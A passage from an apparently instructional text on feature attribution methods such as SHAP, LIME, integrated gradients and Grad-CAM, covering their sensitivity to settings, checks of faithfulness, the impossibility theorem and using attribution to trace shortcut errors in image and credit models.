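TreeSHAP applies only to models made of decision trees and needs access to the trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a way to follow all the sets of features down each tree together instead of one by one. The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is about 800,000 basic steps. One of their medical datasets has 79 features, so going through the sets one by one would mean evaluating about 6 × 10²³ of them.

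TreeSHAP calculates its scores exactly, with no sampling error. Its developers estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute even the basic scores for their kidney disease data. TreeSHAP's scores still depend on how absent features are filled in. It offers two ways to do this, and they give different scores when features are correlated.

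For neural networks, GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. It usually takes much less compute than KernelSHAP, but it only approximates the Shapley values.

### Choices that change the scores

The size of the occluded region determines what the method can find. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) notes that covering a single pixel of an astronomical image has a negligible effect. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and judged 35 by 35 a good trade-off between a sharp map and a smooth one, based on how the maps looked. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the model to recognise it, and a large one can't separate a small cue from its surroundings. If a highlighted spot vanishes when the square size changes, the engineer should cover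 the suspected object exactly.

Changing LIME's kernel width can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an applicant is 48, and the model's score rises by 0.01 for each year of age up to 50 and then falls by 0.02 a year. A straight line fitted to ages 46 to 50 rises by 0.01 a year, so age counts in his favour in this fit. A line fitted to ages 28 to 68, with equal weights, falls by about 0.003 a year, so age counts against him in that fit.

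Amoukou and Brunel observed such reversals on German credit data with 1,000 records and 20 features. When they halved the kernel width used to compute LIME scores for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. According to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers still disagree about how to set the width. A very uneven model needs a narrow kernel, but someone who has only the model's outputs may not know how uneven it is.

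With too few samples, scores differ between runs on the same input. *Green LIME* calls this kind of instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate, so it can hide the problem. It is better to run the method with several seeds and report the spread.

SHAP scores depend on which records are used as background data to supply the baseline values, even when everyone agrees on the population those records should come from. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. If incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000, the average of 100 randomly drawn applicants will typically differ from the population average by about 1,500. This changes the income score by around 15% for Ms Novak, who earns 10,000 more than average, and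 can easily change its sign for someone who earns only 1,000 more than average.

SHAP scores also depend on how the software codes each column. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, replaced exact age with age ranges when computing SHAP scores for an income model, without changing the model. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. A 30-year-old loan applicant may be unusually young for the dataset, but "under 50" describes most people in it, so the recoded age differs little from the baseline. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could bring the score for race close to zero. An auditor should therefore obtain the model's original columns and not rely on scores the lender computed from recoded ones.

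### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Perturbation can create unrealistic inputs. Occlusion can put a grey square over one lung in an X-ray, and KernelSHAP can combine an age of 22 with a credit history of 30 years when it fills in absent features from other applicants. The model's training gives no reason to trust its outputs for such inputs, but the attribution method uses them like any others.

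*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that if occlusion produces an image outside the training distribution, one can't tell whether the output fell because of the place covered or because of the kind of change. Occlusion can also raise the output. For example, a black square over healthy tissue might resemble a collapsed lung and increase the estimated probability of one. The healthy tissue would then get a negative score, as if it had been strong evidence against the disease, when the square had added false evidence for it.

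Choosing suitable replacement values can reduce the problem. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes that random pixels are less likely than a plain grey square to introduce a new feature that the network detects. Image generators can fill in a plausible background, but the scores then also depend on the generator. For tabular data, the remedy is to sample values for the absent features that are consistent with the present ones, which changes what the score means when features are correlated.

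A dishonest vendor can also exploit unrealistic inputs to hide a classifier's unfairness. Hwang and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a classifier can be unfair on real inputs but appear fair on artificial ones. Since SHAP relies heavily on artificial inputs, its scores can make the classifier look harmless. An auditor can guard against this by also comparing real applicants who differ in the protected attribute but are otherwise very similar.

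A simple precaution is to look at a sample of the altered inputs before trusting the scores, and to repeat the analysis with a second kind of filling.

### Choosing between perturbation and gradients

TreeSHAP is the obvious choice for a tree-based model when the trees are available. If only the model's outputs are available, KernelSHAP is generally preferable to LIME for tabular data, because its scores sum to a known total, it has no kernel width to tune, and its sampling error can be measured. Occlusion is better for testing a specific suspicion, such as whether a token on the scan matters. With full access to a neural network, integrated gradients usually needs far less computation than KernelSHAP and handles redundant cues about as well, though the blended inputs along its path can also be unrealistic.

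| Method | Access needed | Cost per decision | Type of data | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | 1 run per region or column | Any, mostly images | Misses cues that back each other up |
| LIME | Outputs | Thousands of runs | Any | Scores change with kernel width and random seed |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Sampled sets × background records | Mostly tables | Sampling error, unrealistic combinations |
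| TreeSHAP | The trees | Trees × leaves × depth², no sampling | Tables | Scores depend on how it fills in absent features |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 pass | Images, text | Zero where the output has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 passes | Images, text, tables | Scores change with the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer | 1 pass | Images | Too coarse for small cues |

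## Checking that the scores reflect the model

An attribution method returns scores for any model, even one that has learned nothing, and the scores alone don't show whether they are faithful. Engineers usually have no right answer to compare them with, because they use attribution when they don't already know how the model uses each feature. The checks below test faithfulness indirectly, roughly in order of the effort they take.

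| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new seeds and baselines | The scores are mostly sampling error, or depend on the comparison | Stable scores can still be wrong |
| Randomise the model's weights | The map doesn't depend on what the model learned | Pure noise also passes |
| Remove the top-ranked features | The model doesn't need the features ranked highest | A feature the model needs may not be a shortcut |
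| Plant a known cue | The scores don't separate a model that exploits the cue from one that doesn't | Real cues may be harder to find |
| Compare demographic groups | The scores are less reliable for some people | They may be equally poor for everyone |

### Repeating the calculation

Suppose ten runs of KernelSHAP with different seeds give Ms Novak's missed payment an average score of −0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The missed payment clearly counted against her. If her part-time work averages −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of that average is about 0.05, as large as the score. The engineer needs more samples before saying whether part-time work counted for or against her. Repeating the calculation with a second reasonable baseline, and with age or race coded differently, shows whether the conclusion depends on those choices.

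*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a finding that SHAP and integrated gradients scores vary considerably when engineers retrain the same network from new random starting weights. The paper itself finds that accurate models of different types can get different SHAP scores even when their predictions agree. This needn't be a fault in SHAP, since two models can make the same predictions using different features. But it means an auditor can't find out which features a vendor's model uses by training a copy that imitates its predictions.

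Stability is a weak requirement. An edge detector is a filter that marks the outlines in a picture without using any model, yet it returns the same map every time.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector. To test this, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset they tried.

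In a photograph of a bird, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which someone who looked only at absolute values would have missed.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit was now unrelated to its label. This version of the test requires fully retraining the model.

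Later work shows why many people were wrong to read these results as a ranking of methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a digit contains only the digit, so highlighting it may be correct for both a trained and a random network. They built tasks where the correct map is known. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. They judged example maps by eye, but the difference is enough to show that the outcome depends on the task.

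Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is the measure of similarity. A common choice, SSIM, multiplies a term for average brightness by this term, computed for matching patches A and B of the two maps:

(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, so the result is close to zero, which counts as a perfect score. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. The other problem is that randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation.

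*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. On one network, averaging narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34. With the second fix, none of the ten methods compared was consistently best.

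The test is still worth running on an engineer's own model because it is quick. If randomising the weights changes the model's output but the map looks the same, the map is no use for debugging that model. The engineer should randomise every layer, keep the signs of the scores, and include a map of pure noise in the comparison to see what a meaningless pass looks like.

### Removing the top-ranked features

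A deletion test removes features one step at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall much faster than when the engineer removes features in random order. Binder and colleagues ran a version that replaced patches of each image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. An engineer who ran only one of these tests could pick a method that does badly on the other.

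Deletion shares occlusion's main weakness, which is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes one response, which is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids the unusual inputs but tests a new model. An X-ray classifier retrained without the metal token might use the lettering instead and lose no accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that the original model did not rely on the token.

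Deletion also can't show why the model needs a feature. Suppose the brightness of the lungs in an X-ray depends on fluid and the exposure setting, while the brightness of the background depends only on the exposure. The best estimate of fluid subtracts the background brightness from the lung brightness. Background brightness is unrelated to disease, but removing it changes the output, so a high score for it is faithful. An engineer who mistook it for a shortcut and retrained the model without it would make the model worse. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attribution methods do better on deletion tests when they give suppressors high scores. That is reasonable if the goal is to find what the model uses, but not if the goal is to find shortcuts.

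### Planting a cue

An engineer can create a case with a known answer by adding a cue to the training data so that the model learns to exploit it, then seeing whether the attribution scores reveal it. Clark and colleagues examined how much such a success is worth. They used photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and prepared three training sets:

- Shortcut: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
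- Balanced: the same watermark on half of each.
- Clean: no watermarks.

Twenty-five networks were trained on each set. The shortcut networks relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on images with the same watermark pattern as their training set, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both test sets.

The researchers then computed scores for one set of test images, with and without the watermark, using five methods, including integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP. For each image, they divided the average score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever set the network was trained on. Networks trained only on images without watermarks highlighted the watermark most strongly. The presence of the watermark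 in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network was trained on the shortcut set or the balanced set explained only 2% or 3%.

Reversing the colour coding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy much the same. But GradientSHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less weight than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because methods with a baseline of zero give little weight to pixels with low numbers. The researchers used default settings throughout, so it is unclear how much a better baseline would help. A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, altered the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave lightness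 more weight in brighter images, regardless of what the network had learned.

These results don't prove that the maps are unfaithful. A network that has learned to discount the watermark also uses those pixels, and the clean networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks affected their outputs too. The researchers also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog". Still, a person looking at the maps would probably have diagnosed a watermark shortcut in all three kinds of network, when only one kind had it.

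A test with a planted cue needs a control, which is a second model trained on data where the cue appears just as often but is unrelated to the label. The engineer should add and remove the cue to confirm that only the first model relies on it, and trust the attribution method only if its scores distinguish the two models. The planted cue should also be no more conspicuous than the real cues the engineer suspects. Even then, the test is easier than finding a defect nobody suspected, because the engineer knows what to look for.

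Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added a cue that the model could not have learned. In their table example, the label depended on two columns, and a third held random numbers during training. At test time, they filled the third column with values that closely followed the model's output. A method that gives this column a high score is picking out something that only correlates with the output. They call this explanatory inversion and report that LIME and SHAP are prone to it in tables, images and text. In the image version, a bright pixel in the corner drew scores away from the shape the model was classifying.

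How much this test shows depends on whether the model ignored the new cue. If it did, the formulas for occlusion and integrated gradients give the cue a score of exactly zero, as does the formula for Shapley values with an ordinary baseline. A clearly non-zero score from an exact calculation means the model reacted to the unfamiliar input, so the attribution method may have been right. An auditor using this test should change only the planted cue and check that the output stays the same.

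The paper also proposes an inversion score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1:

√[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

F, a measure of faithfulness, penalises correct scores. It depends on R, the correlation between the change in a feature's score and the change in the output when someone alters that feature. In a linear model, altering a feature changes its SHAP score and the output by the same amount, so R is 1 and even perfectly faithful scores get an F of 0.71. The proposed remedy alters each feature slightly, without changing the prediction, and shrinks scores that fluctuate. It reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average in synthetic data.

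### Known answers in tables with correlated columns

Researchers can generate tabular data themselves, so that they know which columns matter. Cickovic and Serafino did this in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They were testing an assumption behind SHAP and LIME, that features are independent of one another. Loan amount and monthly repayment, for example, are not independent.

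One simulation study generated 50,000 rows with 50 columns and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the columns plus noise. It fitted four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and compared each attribution method's ranking of the top ten columns with the ranking by true weights. Over 500 repetitions with independent columns, the rank correlation stayed close to 1. With mildly correlated columns (a median correlation of about 0.2, ignoring sign), the typical rank correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative.

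This comparison tests both whether the model learned the true weights and whether the scores reflect the model. If default depends on the loan amount, a random forest may still rely partly on the monthly repayment because the two rise and fall together. A high score for the monthly repayment would then describe the model correctly but give the wrong cause of default. The experiment is good evidence against using SHAP scores to learn what drives default, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the model. Comparing the scores with the fitted weights of the linear regression would have helped to separate the two questions.

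Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting scores for groups of related columns, such as all those about credit behaviour, instead of for each column. Some versions of SHAP account for correlation, but they require an estimate of how all the columns vary together or a diagram of what causes what, and Cickovic and Serafino consider them impractical for routine use.

### Checking each demographic group separately

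An auditor can check LIME by measuring how well its surrogate reproduces the model's outputs near each applicant. The average fit can be high even when the fit for a minority is poor. If the fit averages 0.94 for 900 men and 0.54 for 100 women, the overall average is 0.90, but any comparison of men's and women's attribution scores would use good estimates for the men and bad ones for the women.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that found such gaps by race and sex for LIME, SHAP and other methods, in data on credit, college admissions, health care and reoffending. In one of the studies, the gaps shrank when the model used only features that carried no information about the protected attribute.

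To look for causes, Mhasawade and colleagues simulated a population with two groups and varied the training data. LIME's gap grew when they removed part of one group's range of values from the training data, leaving as little as 20% of the range found in the test data. It also grew when the same feature had a different effect on the outcome in each group, and when they withheld a feature that directly affected the outcome. The increase was larger for neural networks than for linear models. Closing a gap may therefore require better data on the group, and switching to another attribution method might not remove it.

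Scores can differ between demographic groups without a gap in faithfulness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their demographic group. Both get loans, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. A faithful method should therefore give them different scores.

The measure can also create a gap between groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares integrated gradients and SHAP scores for text with the words that people marked as relevant, separately for each group. This tests whether the scores look sensible to people, but the model may have used other words. One of the paper's measures takes roughly the top-scoring half of the words, then divides the number that people also marked by the number that are in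 the top half, marked, or both. For a 20-word comment, the best possible result is 3/10 if people marked three words and 8/10 if they marked eight. If people mark fewer words in comments about one group, that group gets a lower result even when the attribution is equally good.

### The impossibility theorem

Scores can be accurate by their own definition and still not answer the engineer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for questions about small changes to an input, such as whether slightly more savings would raise an applicant's score, or whether the output responds to savings at all. Their theorem has three conditions:

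- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The model may be any member of a rich class of functions, which can behave one way near the input and follow other straight-line segments further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

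Suppose a model adds a function of savings to functions of the other columns. By linearity, the score for savings depends only on the savings function. By completeness, it equals that function's value at the applicant's savings minus its value at the baseline. For an applicant with 10,000 and a baseline of zero, all three of these functions give a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0:

| Savings | 0 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
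|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Slightly higher savings would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C. Someone who sees only the score of 0 can't tell which model it came from. The proof extends this to any score and any pair of local behaviours by changing the function only at inputs away from the applicant's until it gives the required score. So no rule for interpreting the score (such as "a positive score means that more would help") can guarantee a true positive rate above its false positive rate, and so do better than guessing, for every model in the class.

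The guarantee has to hold for every model, and trained networks might not be as bad as the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, whereas engineers usually care about whole regions.

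The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. If the model is linear, every method tested recovers its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it gives the correct result for any sufficiently small change. Comparisons with the baseline are also unaffected. In all three models above, the score of 0 correctly shows that an applicant with 10,000 does no better than one with nothing. A yes/no column such as sex has no nearby values, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although cancelling Shapley values can still produce a misleading zero there.

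The most useful way out is to change the feature and rerun the model. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, they show that n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

Five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output when one suspected feature moves by up to 0.05. A general search takes many more runs. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 to pass 90%, because the effect may appear only for particular combinations.

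### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always applied several attribution methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but few expected the scores themselves to match.

The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. Some measures overstate agreement. For example, COMPAS has only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

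Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each feature, while the second estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. In the earlier savings example, a gradient of 0 and an integrated gradients score of 1 were therefore both correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement is informative only when the methods use the same baseline, the same way of filling in absent features and, where relevant, the same path.

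Practitioners rarely have a procedure for this. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. Building on Sarpong and Commey's protocol, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output (a probability or a raw class score) and divide the input into the same features.
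2. Give them the same baseline and the same way of filling in absent features, as far as the methods allow.
3. Increase the number of samples or steps until each method's scores settle.
4. If they still disagree, write down the question, such as "would this applicant have got the loan without the missed payment?", and answer it by changing that feature and rerunning the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree. This might help a team that is building a new model and wants consistent reports, but it doesn't help anyone investigate a model already in use. The methods could also agree on a wrong answer.

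Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it seems that their scores reflect the model. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* is more confident in its conclusions about fairness because integrated gradients and SHAP agree. But *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with direct interventions on features inside a language model, and found that how well the methods agreed with each other did not track how well they matched the measured effects. Internal features may behave differently from the columns of a loan application, but methods can share a bias in either setting. For example, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and gradient times input both tend to highlight a bright watermark. If a decision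 depends on one feature's role, the engineer should intervene on that feature and measure the effect, even when every method agrees.

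## Tracing model errors to their cause

An engineer who wants to know why a model makes mistakes can use attribution scores as part of a longer procedure:

1. Group the errors into slices, meaning sets of cases that share a property and have an unusually high error rate.
2. Compute scores for the errors in a slice and for similar cases that the model got right.
3. Summarise the scores over many cases.
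4. State a hypothesis about which feature causes the errors.
5. Change that feature and count how many decisions change.
6. Repair the model.
7. Test it again on new data.

Attribution helps in steps 2 and 3 by narrowing down what to test. In an invented example, a pneumonia classifier is 92.7% accurate on 2,000 chest X-rays. Some come from a fixed scanner and others from a portable one, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move.

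| Patients | X-rays | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 1,300 | 26 | 2% |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 400 | 20 | 5% |

### Grouping the errors

The table suggests that the classifier associates portable scans with pneumonia. It doesn't show why, because portable scans differ from fixed ones in several ways. The patient is usually lying down, tubes are more common, and technicians print "PORTABLE" in the corner of many images. The engineer starts with the 60 false alarms on portable scans of healthy patients.

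Some slices look bad only by chance. If a model's true error rate is 7% everywhere, a slice of 20 X-rays has about a 5% chance of containing four or more errors. An engineer who compares 40 such slices should expect about two of them to look this bad. The engineer can identify these slices by checking whether their high error rates disappear in fresh data.

The opposite problem is a slice with too few images to reveal anything. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ slightly in colour. In 98% of the training images, the hospital alone predicted the label. The classifier was 99% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis,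 it was 55% accurate, and only 9% accurate on the worst combination. The validation set had two images of each rare combination, so a list of validation errors would have been almost empty. Before relying on such a list, the engineer should count the images for every combination of label and suspected cue, and collect more where there are few.

### Comparing errors with correct cases

A saliency map of an error may highlight an odd feature that the model also uses when it is right. The engineer therefore needs to compare errors with otherwise similar cases that the model got right.

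Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, provide data that show why. They used three models that divide a photograph into 196 patches and can process it with a patch missing, without filling the gap. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the correct class's probability dropped. Then they divided the largest drop outside the box around the object by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box.

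For one of the models, the ratio averaged 0.64 on photographs that all three models classified correctly and 0.94 on photographs that at least one got wrong. The ratio also depends on the size of the object, so this difference alone does not show that reliance on the background causes errors. Among correctly classified photographs, the ratio was 0.88 for the smallest objects and 0.51 for the largest. Among photographs of the largest objects, the errors had the lower ratio (0.39 against 0.51), and the same reversal appeared in a second model. Photographs of ping-pong balls had average ratios between 3.2 and 4.8 even when every model was right.

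The engineer should match on the true class and on anything already known to affect the maps, such as object size or scanner type. Matching on the cause would hide it, because it would then be equally common in the errors and the correct cases. In the example, the engineer pairs the 60 false alarms with 60 correctly classified portable scans of healthy patients of similar age, with tubes in the same proportion of scans. The engineer doesn't match on the printed word because nobody suspects it yet.

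The choice of output to explain also matters. Suppose a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, with raw scores of 6 for wolf and 5 for husky, and snow in the picture adds 2 to each. A map for "wolf" highlights the snow, but without the snow the scores would be 4 and 3, and the answer would still be "wolf". Maps for both the predicted and the true class show that the snow supports both, and a map of the difference between the two raw scores assigns the snow a value of zero. Raw scores are preferable to probabilities because the probability of "wolf" also rises when the score of some third class falls. A pneumonia classifier with a single output needs only one map per X-ray, since evidence for pneumonia is also evidence against the healthy class.

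### Summarising many maps

A few memorable maps are a poor guide to a whole slice. If someone can name the regions that matter, the simplest summary is a count. The engineer computes integrated gradients for all 120 X-rays, adds up the scores within each region, and notes which region contributes most towards "pneumonia":

| Region with the highest total | False alarms | Matched correct cases |
|---|---|---|
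| Printed word | 41 | 15 |
| Lungs | 12 | 30 |
| Tubes | 5 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 9 |

The word is now the leading candidate for the cause of the false alarms. It appears in 54 of them but only 24 of the correct cases. Where it appears, it usually has the highest total in both groups (41 of 54 and 15 of 24), so the model probably uses it in correct decisions too.

This count depends on someone having drawn a box around the corner text. Clustering the maps requires no list of regions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced a method for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the steps are:

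1. Compute a map for every image of a class, usually with LRP, and optionally shrink it to a coarse grid.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. A common formula for the strength of the link between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones.
3. Put the strengths in a matrix S and its row totals on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = I − D⁻¹S. Take the few eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each map's entries in these eigenvectors become its new coordinates.
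4. Cluster the maps by these coordinates, or plot them, and look at example images from each cluster.

The third step places strongly linked maps close together. If the maps form two connected groups with no links between them, L has exactly two eigenvalues of zero, and all the maps in a group get the same coordinates. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one strategy the model uses for the class.

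The first famous case involved horse photographs and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recounts the case and recreates the analysis. The classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection in which many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in a corner. One cluster of maps highlighted the tag instead of the horse. Test accuracy had not revealed the problem, because the test photographs had the tag too. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". People now call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

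Delzer and Bender found clustering much harder to use on other data. They built sets of 1,000 images in which a known cue predicted the label, with only ten images in each rare combination of cue and label. When the cue was the brightness of a plain background, SpRAy sorted almost every image correctly. In photographs of faces, the cue for "smiling" was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only six did. When the cue for blond hair was the person's gender, the researchers couldn't obtain usable clusters.

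Some of the failures came from clusters that were real but unexpected. In the tissue images, one cluster consisted of pictures with a black bar across them, and some of the face clusters followed the background colour. These patterns hindered researchers looking for a particular cue, but an engineer without one in mind might have found either pattern useful.

Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps and drew the boundaries by hand. They tried many settings and already knew which cue they had planted. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced even their better results. Clear, attractive maps didn't help much, and some of the best clusters came from maps that were hard to read. Success seemed to depend on maps being similar within a group and different from those in other groups. An engineer should treat a cluster as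 a source of hypotheses and check whether it still appears when the layer or settings change.

### When the cause is missing from the image

A saliency map can only score what is in the image, so it can miss an error caused by something absent. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a classifier for sheep and cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The classifier learned to recognise sheep by the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one such mistake, a Grad-CAM map mostly highlighted the sheep. An engineer might have concluded from the map that the animal looked like a cow, when the error was caused by the missing square.

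The researchers found the square by searching the training data. They computed the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with respect to the model's weights for the misclassified image and for each training image. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is high when a further training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The training images with the strongest influence on the mistake were sheep with red squares. The researchers then computed how sensitive the cosine was to each pixel of such an image, and the resulting map highlighted the square.

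They tested these maps on a different set of small photographs. They took influential training images, kept only the 20% of pixels with the highest scores, and trained the model for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps therefore contain information about which training pixels matter, although the sheep example involves a single, very conspicuous planted cue.

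A precaution that takes less work is to compute ordinary maps for correctly classified training images as well as for test errors. In the sheep experiment, the square was present in those training images, so an ordinary map could have highlighted it. In the X-ray example, the same problem affects the 40 pneumonia patients whom the classifier missed on fixed scans. None of those scans has the word "PORTABLE", so no map of them can highlight it. The engineer considers the word only because of the false alarms.

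### Changing the suspected feature

A useful hypothesis specifies a feature, the direction of its effect and a result that would refute it. The engineer writes, "The printed word raises the pneumonia score and causes most of the false alarms on portable scans. If fewer than 30 of the 60 false alarms disappear when I remove the word, I am wrong." Writing this down before the test makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result.

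New data can provide a first test. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that differed between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined classifiers trained this way and found that they did very well on held-out images from the same collections. But saliency maps highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs, and performance fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals.

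Testing on external data confirmed that the classifiers had learned something specific to their training collections. It couldn't confirm which of the highlighted cues was responsible, because a new hospital differs from the old ones in many ways at once. Good external results would not have ruled out shortcuts either, because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, a shortcut may still work at a new hospital, for example one that marks its X-rays in the same way.

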